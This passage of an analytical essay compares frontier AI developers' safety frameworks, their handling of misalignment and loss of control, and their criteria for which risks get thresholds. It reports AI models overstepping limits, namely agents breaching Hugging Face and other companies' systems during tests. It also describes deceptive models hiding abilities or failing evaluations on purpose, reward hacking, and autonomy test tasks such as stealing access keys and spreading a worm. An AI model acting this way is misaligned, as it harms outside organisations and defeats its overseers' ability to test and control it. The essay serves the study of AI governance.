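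Competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power are harder to dismiss, because the experts ranked both near the top and METR recorded neither as a threat in any of the twelve frameworks. No developer can test a single model for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also excludes structural risks, which arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives, because its list was not designed to cover them. But a framework can still make a race between companies better or worse. For instance, OpenAI's clause about competitors lets it relax its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and if it announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. A reviewer could fairly ask whether that clause restrains the race or gives OpenAI an excuse to join it, but one who only counted risk domains would miss the question.

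Saeri and colleagues also looked for the 24 categories in the annual reports, AI policies and other public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. A language model classified the text first, and people checked every classification. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they were not publicly listed. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it stated that the risk exists, even if it described no response.

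Few frameworks name discrimination, but developers evidently discuss it in other documents. They discuss misalignment much less there, so when a developer leaves it out of its framework, outsiders may find no public statement about it.

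## The missing misalignment and loss-of-control risks

The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentioned the risk that a model might act against its developers' wishes, but only briefly, and critics soon objected. Since 2025 these three companies and Meta have written more about it. In 2026 some of the developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

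Arguments about this gap often treat three separate tasks as one. A developer can test a model's autonomous abilities, such as whether it can run a copy of itself on a server it has rented. It can test whether the model deceives the people who train and test it, for example by failing a test on purpose. It can also prepare for a deceptive model by building safeguards that would still work if the model tried to get around them. Doing one of these tasks doesn't accomplish the others. For example, testing whether a model can copy itself doesn't show whether it would ever try, and a model that fails the test may be hiding the ability.

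### What the first frameworks contained

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) named two sources of catastrophic risk: misuse, and autonomy and replication. It warned that autonomous models might behave "in ways contrary to the intent of their designers or users" because methods for steering models were imperfect. Such a model could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse it. That is a fair description of misalignment, though Anthropic didn't use the word there.

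Anthropic's tests measured autonomous abilities. The company gave five sample tasks for deciding whether a model had reached ASL-3, the safety level above that of its models at the time. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a mistyped web address and use it to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread a language model agent to poorly secured computers, and the worm had to keep running on a third machine after testers shut down the first two. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

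For these tests, Anthropic wanted a version of the model trained to be as helpful and compliant as possible, so that it wouldn't refuse. This is a sensible way to measure ability, because a refusal could hide a skill that someone who stole the model might bring out by retraining it. But the same tests can't show what the model would do of its own accord.

Anthropic did anticipate deception, warning that a misaligned model at the next level, ASL-4, might be aware enough to conceal its abilities in some tests. Its early ideas for that level included an "affirmative case" from the developer that its models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe on their own. It also suggested automatic monitoring for attempts to copy out a model's weights or alter training runs. These were only guesses, and Anthropic expected the final version to look very different. But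 it did promise to define the ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model.

OpenAI (2023) made model autonomy one of its four tracked categories. A model would reach the Critical level if it could survive and replicate with minimal instructions, copy itself out past the company's security, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI reasoned that people would find a self-replicating model very difficult to control. OpenAI put its deception tests in the persuasion category, alongside social engineering tests. The levels in that category measured how well a model could change people's beliefs. They were of little use for detecting whether a model was deceiving OpenAI itself, because a model that is bad at changing voters' minds could still deliberately fail a test.

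The same framework has one sentence on planning for a misaligned model. OpenAI wrote that to protect against Critical risk, it needed "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" that it wouldn't begin Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. OpenAI didn't explain what would count as dependable evidence.

Google DeepMind (2024) treated even autonomy as a kind of misuse risk. Its one autonomy level covered a self-replicating model, and the company described the danger as what could happen if people misused that model. It mentioned "misaligned AI" only in a list of possible future work, noting that protecting against it might require new tests and control measures.

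| First framework | Tests of autonomous abilities | Tests for deceiving developers | Plan for a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Sample tasks and a pass mark | Named as a difficulty for later tests | Sketched for ASL-4 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Four risk levels | Deception tests under persuasion only | One sentence, for Critical risk |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | One level, as a misuse risk | None | Left to future work |

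The complaint that the first frameworks left out misalignment is correct for Google DeepMind's framework but overstated for the other two. But none of the three set a test for deception whose result would require the developer to act.

### The critics' case

Campos, the founder of SaferAI, criticized Anthropic's policy five weeks after it took effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he complained that Anthropic "labels misalignment risks as 'speculative' with minimal justification". This complaint was a little unfair, since Anthropic had used the word to describe its guesses about the higher safety levels in general.

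Campos had a better argument about the word "unlikely". Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model posed no threat of escaping by itself, because it was unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple security. Campos replied that for a catastrophic risk it matters hugely whether "unlikely" means one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand, because nobody understood the models well enough. By comparison, American regulators require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years.

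Campos also reported that forecasters and researchers he asked put the annual chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and as high as 5%. An informal poll of people around him is weak evidence for such a number, but his point about "unlikely" doesn't depend on it.

Google DeepMind's framework drew the most direct criticism on misalignment. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, wrote on the day it appeared that its deployment safety practices were "kinda vague and only about misuse" (*DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*). In a longer post the next day, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), he approved of the risk categories but objected that the company hadn't connected any safeguard to a test result. He also couldn't tell whether "deployment" included the company's own use of its models.

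Internal use matters because most protections against misuse are designed for outsiders. A filter that blocks customers' questions about pathogens does not prevent a model from leaving a flaw in the training code it helps the company write. Stein-Perlman thought much of the risk might come from companies using their models to develop AI.

In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, agreed that the framework "only targets misuse". He accepted that a model probably wouldn't threaten its developers for a while, but he was less confident of this than DeepMind seemed to be and wanted the company to start checking immediately. He also thought the autonomy level came far too late, calling it "a five alarm fire". He had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's High threshold for autonomy in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

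Mowshowitz suspected a deeper disagreement with Google DeepMind about whether models are aligned by default. The company's wording suggested to him that it assumed they are, unless something specific goes wrong. He thought misalignment was likely unless developers got many things right. If the company's apparent assumption is correct, it can reasonably watch for warning signs and respond when they appear. If Mowshowitz is correct, a lack of warning signs isn't enough, and the company needs good evidence that a model is safe before giving it much power.

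Later researchers developed the argument in terms of risk management. Stelling and colleagues warn that a model could undermine the process meant to control it by concealing its abilities or evading restrictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI, examined five companies' documents in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It judged them worse than the basic risk assessments of mature industries, where the worst accident would be far less severe than extinction and "the system being assessed cannot actively subvert the assessment itself".

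### Why the developers waited

The developers' main defence was that other dangers would come first. Anthropic wrote that it had focused its tests on the sources of catastrophe that it thought most likely to arise first and that it could reasonably assess. In the comments under Stein-Perlman's longer post, a Google DeepMind employee conceded that the framework covered only misuse, and said this was because deliberate misuse seemed likely to appear earlier.

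The companies seem to have been right that biological risks would come before loss-of-control risks. By early 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026. But a framework is supposed to set out, before a danger arrives, what a company will do about it, as the first ones did for biology. A risk that will probably come later can reasonably get less attention at first, but it still needs a plan. Anthropic's promise to define the next level's tests in advance was a reasonable compromise.

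The disagreement also depends on how much time there is to improve the rules. A reader who replied to Campos thought there would be many chances to do so unless AI advanced extremely quickly. Campos doubted that companies would use those chances. Defenders of the first policies had told him that later versions would be more ambitious, and he asked for an example of any industry where that had happened within five years.

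Another reason for waiting was that a model's aims are hard to measure, since a model that is good at deception should also be good at passing tests for it. A company can hardly promise to act on a test result that nobody knows how to obtain. But it can test for the abilities that deception would require, and Google DeepMind wrote a threshold on that basis within nine months of its first framework.

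The companies also had other teams working on alignment. Anthropic described its policy as complementary to that work, and OpenAI called its framework "just one piece" of its approach, which its Superalignment team would contribute to. Alignment research is necessary, because a company can't adopt safeguards that don't exist, but it is less useful as a commitment. Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of already breaking a public promise to give its superalignment work a certain amount of computing power, and of driving out its leading safety staff. Nothing in the framework obliged OpenAI to slow down if alignment research fell behind.

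### New thresholds and research categories

Google DeepMind changed its list first. In February 2025 it added deceptive alignment to version 2.0 of its framework, with plans for detecting and monitoring it, according to the summary of Google DeepMind (2025) in AGORA. That September, it called this approach exploratory and announced further protocols for misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. In about sixteen months, it had moved from treating autonomy as misuse to describing a loss of control.

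OpenAI appeared to go the other way, as its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks autonomy, apart from AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI placed long-range autonomy and related abilities in its Research Categories, and explained that it was still developing threat models and tests for them.

Yet OpenAI also wrote more about misalignment than before. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman was glad that the new version prominently discussed misalignment during internal deployment, and he preferred this to the "one extremely frustrating sentence" in the old version. He still called the new version "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". He was worried about the safeguards it suggested against misalignment, and OpenAI didn't state how confident it would have to be that its safeguards worked.

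A reviewer who only counts domains, as in METR's tally, would see that OpenAI had dropped autonomy but miss the new material on safeguards. OpenAI has since published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations. That document has a risk tier for loss of control, so whether a reviewer finds that OpenAI covers this risk now depends partly on which of the two frameworks they read.

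Anthropic's current threshold, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The threshold is met when such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where a model could influence how developers train its successors or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Stein-Perlman had a similar worry in 2024. The threshold also depends on how people use a model, which a test of ability alone would miss.

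At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to publish Risk Reports on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

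The standard resembles the "affirmative case" of 2023 but carries a weaker obligation. Anthropic's first policy required it to pause if it couldn't meet the requirements for a model's safety level, so if Anthropic had kept its sketch of the affirmative case, it would have had to make that case in order to continue. Anthropic now says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument is persuasive when competitors are close behind, but it leaves outsiders with only a promised report, when they might have had a commitment to stop.

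Meta added a loss-of-control domain in April 2026. The four companies' revisions partly answer Campos's question about whether companies would improve their policies within five years. Several took less than three years to make one narrow improvement, naming misalignment, but they have made much less progress towards committing to a response.

### Does naming the risk cover it?

Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the twelve frameworks they scored. Companies typically described open research directions instead of measures they could already use, whereas for a biological threshold they can promise filters, restricted access and better security.

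SaferAI assesses safeguards under risk treatment, where the median score was 21% and the peer ceiling was 54%. These scores also cover protection against theft and misuse, so they don't measure loss-of-control safeguards alone. SaferAI's written finding is more specific and suggests that loss of control would score lower on its own.

When security and limits on a model's use aren't enough, SaferAI wants companies to provide positive evidence that the model is safe, through what it calls assurance processes. One form is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument a safety case can use.

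| Argument | What the developer must show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm | The model improves, or hides what it can do |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the abilities | The model finds a route that testers missed |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt the harm | The model behaves well only during tests |

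The early autonomy tests supported an inability argument, which works best for weak models. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic accepts that a case for safety may at first rely heavily on what models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage, along with internal restrictions, code review and monitoring, which support a control argument. This progression is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing when the inability argument stops working.

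People who worry about misalignment disagree about how much control measures can reduce the risk. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, one commenter thought that developers could use ASL-4 models with less than a 5% risk by applying existing kinds of countermeasures very carefully, but that getting below 1% would probably take stronger methods. Another doubted this because tests of control rely on human attackers being better than the model at getting around safeguards, which becomes less certain as models improve. The second commenter also feared that a cautious company with a competitor only months behind would spend too little on control even if the methods worked.

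A named domain is also hard to judge if the company hasn't decided how much risk it will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this in SaferAI's assessment. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" against sabotage without giving a probability, so Campos's objection to "unlikely" applies here too. Companies might disagree about whether an argument that leaves a one in a hundred chance of disaster is strong enough.

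Naming misalignment is still useful because it gives staff a reason to test for it and outsiders a place to look for the results. The useful things for a framework's reader to check, though, are what result would trigger a response, whether the response includes a working safeguard, and what the company would do without one. Google DeepMind has a trigger and Anthropic describes the evidence it would want, but SaferAI's finding suggests that companies usually lack the safeguard itself.

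### Agents that broke into outside systems

In summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Those breaches affected three companies.

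Outside reviewers have published little about what these incidents mean for the frameworks. METR's latest comparison and SaferAI's scores predate the incidents, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

The incidents support the critics on one point. The harm happened during a company's own testing, with no sign of a malicious user, so rules about public release would not have prevented it. Frameworks rely on testing to reveal danger, but in these cases the testing gave the models an opportunity to cause harm.

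Cases where an agent breaks into another company to finish its task are weaker evidence for concerns about deceptive alignment. Such an agent is misaligned in a broad sense, because it pursues its goal in a way its developers didn't intend. But it need not have a hidden long-term aim or be pretending to share its developers' values. A threshold for deceptive reasoning could miss an agent that ignores limits without deceiving anyone, so a framework needs to consider both kinds of behavior.

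A defender of OpenAI's shorter list could argue that its cyber domain covered some loss-of-control risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited early evidence that Astra, another of its upcoming models, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had already paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A model that is very good at hacking is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it exceeds its instructions, so the same threshold can prompt a response to both risks. But the cyber domain hadn't prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved a different model.

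### OpenAI's response

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. It told reporters that its new safeguards were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the breach. It had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

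OpenAI's new safeguards combine monitoring, alignment and security. Classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. OpenAI also added controls during training to discourage deception, attempts to bypass safeguards, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. This overhead is substantial, so the change goes beyond wording.

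Infosecurity Magazine reported that the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. This is reassuring only if a model can't do serious damage in that time. Under Anthropic's 2023 sketch for ASL-4, testers should confirm that a model can't cause harm quickly enough to evade detection.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI was responsible for the framework by then. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

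In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a separate document on how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI admitted that its current models didn't yet fully follow it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*. Such a document gives OpenAI a target for training, but it doesn't determine what the company must do when a model behaves badly.

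On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which groups its safeguards by stage. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. It tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour when staff use a model internally, and it guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. Misalignment is much more prominent than it was in 2023, and the document addresses internal use, which Stein-Perlman had asked about. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by then, or whether the new version will set thresholds for the abilities that the 2025 version left in its Research Categories.

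## Do the inclusion criteria suit the developers?

OpenAI has no thresholds for long-range autonomy or self-replication because it thinks the threat models for those risks are too immature to meet its inclusion criteria. Meta uses similar criteria. Each company wrote its own, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the criteria select the worst risks or the ones easiest for the company to manage.

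### What each test lets in and keeps out

Meta published a framework on 3 February 2025, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). OpenAI adopted its own inclusion criteria that April and acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's framework had informed them. The table compares OpenAI's criteria with those in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of Meta's policy. A risk must meet all of a company's criteria to be included.

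| Test | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The company can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | The same, plus at least one scenario on that pathway that Meta can simulate |
| Measurable | The company can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for severe harm | No separate test |
| Severe (Meta: catastrophic) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm |
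| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) without frontier AI | The same, but without general-purpose AI and with no date |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent it | The same |

A risk can be plausible even if it has never happened. A biological attack is plausible because a developer can set out the stages. OpenAI tests its models on five of them, from the first idea for a weapon to releasing it. A general fear that AI will make societies unstable doesn't qualify until someone describes how that would happen.

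The risk of cyberattack is easy to measure, since testers can give a model a protected network and see whether it breaks in, but a slow decline in public trust is hard to measure. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it can usually measure a scenario that it can simulate, so its four criteria are probably about as strict as OpenAI's five.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) referred only to "many individuals" when describing severity. The newer figure is clearer, but it can exclude a disaster that harms 500 people, which the older wording could have covered. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for concentrating its strictest rules on critical threats. Meta's definition has no number, so outsiders can't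 tell where its limit lies.

The "net new" test excludes harms that people can already cause just as easily with older tools. It excludes less than its name suggests, because a familiar harm counts as new if AI makes it much cheaper or lets different people cause it. Meta includes large-scale fraud, for example, because it is concerned about a model that runs confidence tricks for far less money or time than criminals would otherwise need.

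The final test covers a pandemic or a sudden attack on a power grid, but excludes harm that builds slowly enough for people to respond. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail its tests because they unfold gradually or people can partly remedy them. It leaves these to other safety and integrity processes, which its framework doesn't name.

### The charge that the tests favour developers

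In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. This restriction could discourage companies from building good tests, because a company without a test for a risk can say the risk isn't measurable and avoid a threshold it might otherwise have to set and act on. OpenAI reduces this problem with its Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests and to review the findings periodically. But it sets no deadline, so a risk could stay in these categories indefinitely.

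Coggins and colleagues' objection to the "net new" test would be stronger if OpenAI compared each model with the AI already available, but OpenAI's example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can still influence the result by how it describes the outcome. For example, election interference by one person with $1,000 might be new, even though election interference in general is not.

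The severity and speed tests are harder to defend against the charge that they suit the developers. Together they exclude most harms that accumulate across many small cases, which is part of what the Future of Life Institute's panellist meant by an "overly narrow" definition of danger. Mowshowitz partly defends the speed test, because he thinks there is good reason to leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts. He doubts this applies to persuasion, because people an AI had persuaded might no longer want to undo the effects. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list under these criteria without saying which one persuasion failed.

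Judging by its wording, the speed test has another weakness. It excludes a harm if a feasible remedy exists, even if no one has promised to use it. A company could know how to make a product less harmful, delay the change because people would use the product less, and still correctly describe the harm as remediable.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revision divided safety experts, and that several praised it for making the risk categories clearer. Published criteria at least give critics something definite to dispute, which makes a company easier to challenge than if it simply listed three domains.

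### Two risks put through OpenAI's tests

OpenAI has not published a test-by-test assessment of the risks it excludes. The following table illustrates how nuclear and radiological weapons, and gradual harm to chatbot users, might fare on each test. Gradual harm includes emotional dependence, or a chatbot worsening a distressed person's condition over months of conversation.

| Test | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Gradual harm to users |
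|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Arguable, because an attacker needs much more than information | Yes for one person; arguable for thousands |
| Measurable | Only partly, without access to classified research | Partly, by studying users |
| Severe | Yes for nuclear weapons; less clear for radiological ones | Only if OpenAI adds the cases together |
| Net new | Yes for a small group; no for a state that already has the weapons | Depends on how OpenAI describes the harm |
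| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually no, though a death is irreversible |

OpenAI gives reasons for its decision on nuclear weapons. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and an attacker would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. OpenAI concludes that it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. These reasons fit the tests for plausibility and measurability best, although OpenAI doesn't connect them to particular tests. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and checks whether they do.

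The argument works less well for radiological weapons. A device that scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion needs no fissile material, so one of the main barriers to building a nuclear weapon doesn't apply. OpenAI says only that nuclear weapons are likely to be much more severe and that research on them will inform its work on radiological ones. That justifies studying nuclear weapons first, but it doesn't show that a radiological attack would fail to meet the inclusion criteria. It might kill few people and still cause enormous economic damage by contaminating a city centre.

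The six companies in METR's comparison whose frameworks cover radiological and nuclear weapons face the same secrecy rules. OpenAI apparently wants its tests to track the danger closely before it sets a threshold, while the others are willing to list the danger with less complete evidence. The criteria don't settle which approach is right, because how closely tests must track the danger is a matter of judgement.

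Whether gradual harm meets OpenAI's severity test depends first on how OpenAI counts cases. Its definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths or injuries to occur in one incident. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to grave injury in one of every 100,000. Those 5,000 injuries would together be enough to meet the test, but each would fall far short of it if OpenAI assessed them separately.

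Measurement is also difficult, but for a different reason than with nuclear weapons. OpenAI has users it can study, and says it studies how its models affect emotional well-being. But its criterion calls for tests of capability, and a chatbot can harm a vulnerable person without being especially capable. The harm may depend more on how readily the chatbot agrees with the person, or on how the product encourages long conversations.

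Gradual harm most clearly fails the speed test. Developers can notice complaints, change a model and see whether things improve, which they couldn't do once an engineered pandemic had begun. This is a reasonable ground for treating the two risks differently. But it assumes the company is looking for the harm and will act on it, and any remedy comes too late for the people who die in the meantime. A developer could defend either including or excluding this risk under OpenAI's wording, although excluding it is the more natural reading.

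### Cohere's written exclusion

Cohere, unusually, explains why it excluded particular risks. It considers research on the likelihood of nuclear, radiological, autonomy and self-replication risks too immature. SaferAI gave this explanation a low score, but most other companies wrote less.

The explanation is somewhat convincing, because researchers could easily mistake an impressive test result for a forecast. Cohere also makes a claim that critics can check by looking at whether later studies have better methods.

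But a danger can be large even when the evidence about it is poor. Cohere treats the lack of mature research as a reason to exclude risks and do nothing more about them, while OpenAI, facing similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons and self-replication, promises further research. OpenAI's response makes more sense, because if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, a developer should want to find out.

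Cohere also applies its explanation to risks that differ widely in how easily a company can study them. Secrecy limits outside research on nuclear weapons, but any developer can test whether its model can carry out tasks on its own, and Anthropic's 2023 policy included sample tasks. Cohere might have had a better argument if it had tested its models and found them too weak, and readers would then also have known when to expect a review. Its explanation is more open than saying nothing, but it gives little reason to think the excluded risks are unimportant.

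### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) gives the fullest defence of selective lists. Developers fund the Forum, so it is defending its own members' practice.

Its argument starts from the fact that many developers already have general policies for managing AI risks. These policies can work by observing harm and correcting it. A framework adds another layer of scrutiny for dangers where that approach might fail. The Forum identifies four features that such dangers share:

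- The model makes the danger worse than existing tools do.
- The harm could be severe and widespread.
- There is a credible pathway to it.
- It could happen at once or be irreversible.

If a danger may give little warning and can't be undone, a developer needs to decide beforehand which test result will make it add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum argues that thresholds also help with timing. A company can avoid building expensive protections years before its models need them, but it still has to start planning before the first attack. This reasoning suits biological weapons much better than harms that are already occurring.

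The Forum also stresses how broad the technology is. A nuclear reactor is a defined product with known uses, whereas people can use a general AI model for almost anything, so a developer can't give every possible harm the most intensive treatment. Risk managers in nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, and so do governments. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

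The Forum also thinks that jurisdictions generally recognise the dangers of mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, while views of other AI harms vary more with culture. Engineers can more easily set common limits where people already agree on what to prevent. The Forum says that an improbable scenario can still be credible and deserve inclusion if its consequences are bad enough, and that developers should revise their lists as they learn more.

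This is a persuasive case for a short list, but it doesn't show how long the list should be. Manipulation of a close election could be quick and might be irreversible, so it could meet all four conditions. The Forum also puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's figure. A developer could therefore accept the Forum's whole argument and still need a longer list than OpenAI's.

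The defence also depends on other policies dealing with what the framework leaves out. OpenAI assigns persuasion to its Model Spec, to a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and to investigations of misuse. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec directs models to help users make their own decisions. For harm to users, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from the same month. But outsiders can't tell from a policy about how a model should behave how much manipulation or harm would make OpenAI withdraw the model. Risks that build up slowly may not need capability thresholds, but they do need an agreed point at which the company will act.

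### Self-interest or sensible priorities?

A company trying to save money and a company trying to focus on catastrophes could write the same short list of risks. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the excluded risks tend to be the more expensive ones to address.

OpenAI's inclusion criteria mostly don't suit OpenAI. Its framework covers cyberattack and AI self-improvement, which a company trying to avoid inconvenient limits would have been tempted to omit because they overlap with the coding and research that its models are supposed to do well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, which meant stronger safeguards. Excluding nuclear weapons benefits OpenAI very little, since few customers are likely to pay for help with a bomb and its models are supposed to refuse anyway.

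The charge that the criteria suit developers better fits the omission of gradual harm to users, because some remedies could make a chatbot less engaging or reduce how long people use it. That gives developers a motive to leave this harm out, but they also have a legitimate reason, because thresholds suit the problem badly. The evidence from cyber is limited too, since OpenAI chose that domain before it knew what burdens the choice would bring. For self-improvement, reaching the High level requires only tighter security, so including it places little burden on OpenAI until a model approaches Critical.

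Analysts can also check whether developers apply their criteria consistently. OpenAI justifies tracking self-improvement by calling it a "potentially irremediable" risk, although its published test doesn't include the word "potentially". It also describes the acceleration it fears as "hard-to-track", even though the category has to be measurable. Meta includes scams that may take months, despite its speed test. For loss of control, Meta lists failures of the mechanisms for controlling a model, such as the company's ability to understand a system before deploying it. These failures could lead to a catastrophe but aren't catastrophes themselves.

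In all of these cases the developers interpreted their tests loosely to include a risk, which is evidence that they didn't write the tests merely to exclude risks. But it also means that the tests don't determine which risks are on the list. If a risk only needs to be potentially irremediable, Mowshowitz's argument about persuasion might be enough to include manipulation.

Governments, which don't share the companies' interests, also concentrate on large and sudden harms. California's law counts only harm from a single incident, so it can exclude slow harm even more firmly than OpenAI's wording does. But the law's thresholds for harm are far lower than OpenAI's, and the EU code includes manipulation. These choices support the kind of criteria that developers use, but they suggest that OpenAI's threshold is high and its list of risks is short.

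OpenAI has had to respond to these rules in its Frontier Governance Framework, which uses the lower limits and lists all four kinds of CBRN weapon, along with harmful manipulation. But its detailed CBRN tiers above the lowest mention only biological and chemical threats. It has no detailed tiers for manipulation, which it says monitoring after release may address better. Either these risks are difficult to measure or OpenAI did the minimum it thought the rules required. Google DeepMind has measured how far its model can change people's beliefs, so testing for manipulation is possible, though OpenAI could reply that such a test doesn't closely track the potential for severe harm.

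Loss of control offers slightly better evidence of a bad incentive. In the same document, OpenAI sets out three tiers for autonomy and deception and calls most of the tiers exploratory. It had considered both areas too immature for thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Legal requirements may have prompted OpenAI to attempt a measure it had little reason to finish under its own criteria. But OpenAI had also had more time to do the research, so the timing alone doesn't prove this.

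Some mistakes in choosing risks may have nothing to do with self-interest. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A similar misjudgement could lead a developer to dismiss a real danger as implausible and leave it out of its framework. To outsiders, that omission would look the same as one made out of self-interest.

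Internal records would help distinguish between these explanations much better than published lists do. They could show which risks staff proposed, which test each one failed, and whether executives rejected a domain after hearing what it would cost. Without them, the evidence only modestly supports the charge that developers deliberately chose criteria that suit them, though it much better supports the narrower complaint that the tests leave a developer free to reach the answer it prefers.

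OpenAI's rewrite of its framework should provide a harder test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company began it as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, so OpenAI now knows much more about how its commitments constrain it. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour were slowing releases. This suggests that it will delay or withhold models over a risk its 2025 criteria left without thresholds, at least after a public breach. If the new framework weakens the cyber threshold, or adds an inclusion criterion that cyberattack would not meet, OpenAI will need to justify the change by more than the burden of meeting its commitments.

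## The demand that developers look for risks not yet on any list

The disputes over misalignment, manipulation and harm to chatbot users concern dangers that researchers had already described, so critics could see that a framework left them out. Critics can't spot the omission of a danger no one has thought of, so reviewers also ask developers for open-ended risk identification, a search for risks that isn't limited to the domains a framework already lists.

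The idea comes from established risk management, in which people identify hazards before they measure them. Someone has to recognise a pump as a hazard before an engineer can calculate how often it will fail and what would happen next. Stelling and colleagues think early identification matters especially for frontier AI, because developers are trying to build abilities that no earlier system had, and the risks may differ from the ones people expected.

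Developers accepted part of this argument when they signed the Seoul commitments and agreed to red-team their models for "severe and novel threats". All twelve companies that SaferAI scored had signed, so it is fair to expect their frameworks to explain how they look for novel threats.

### How such a search would work

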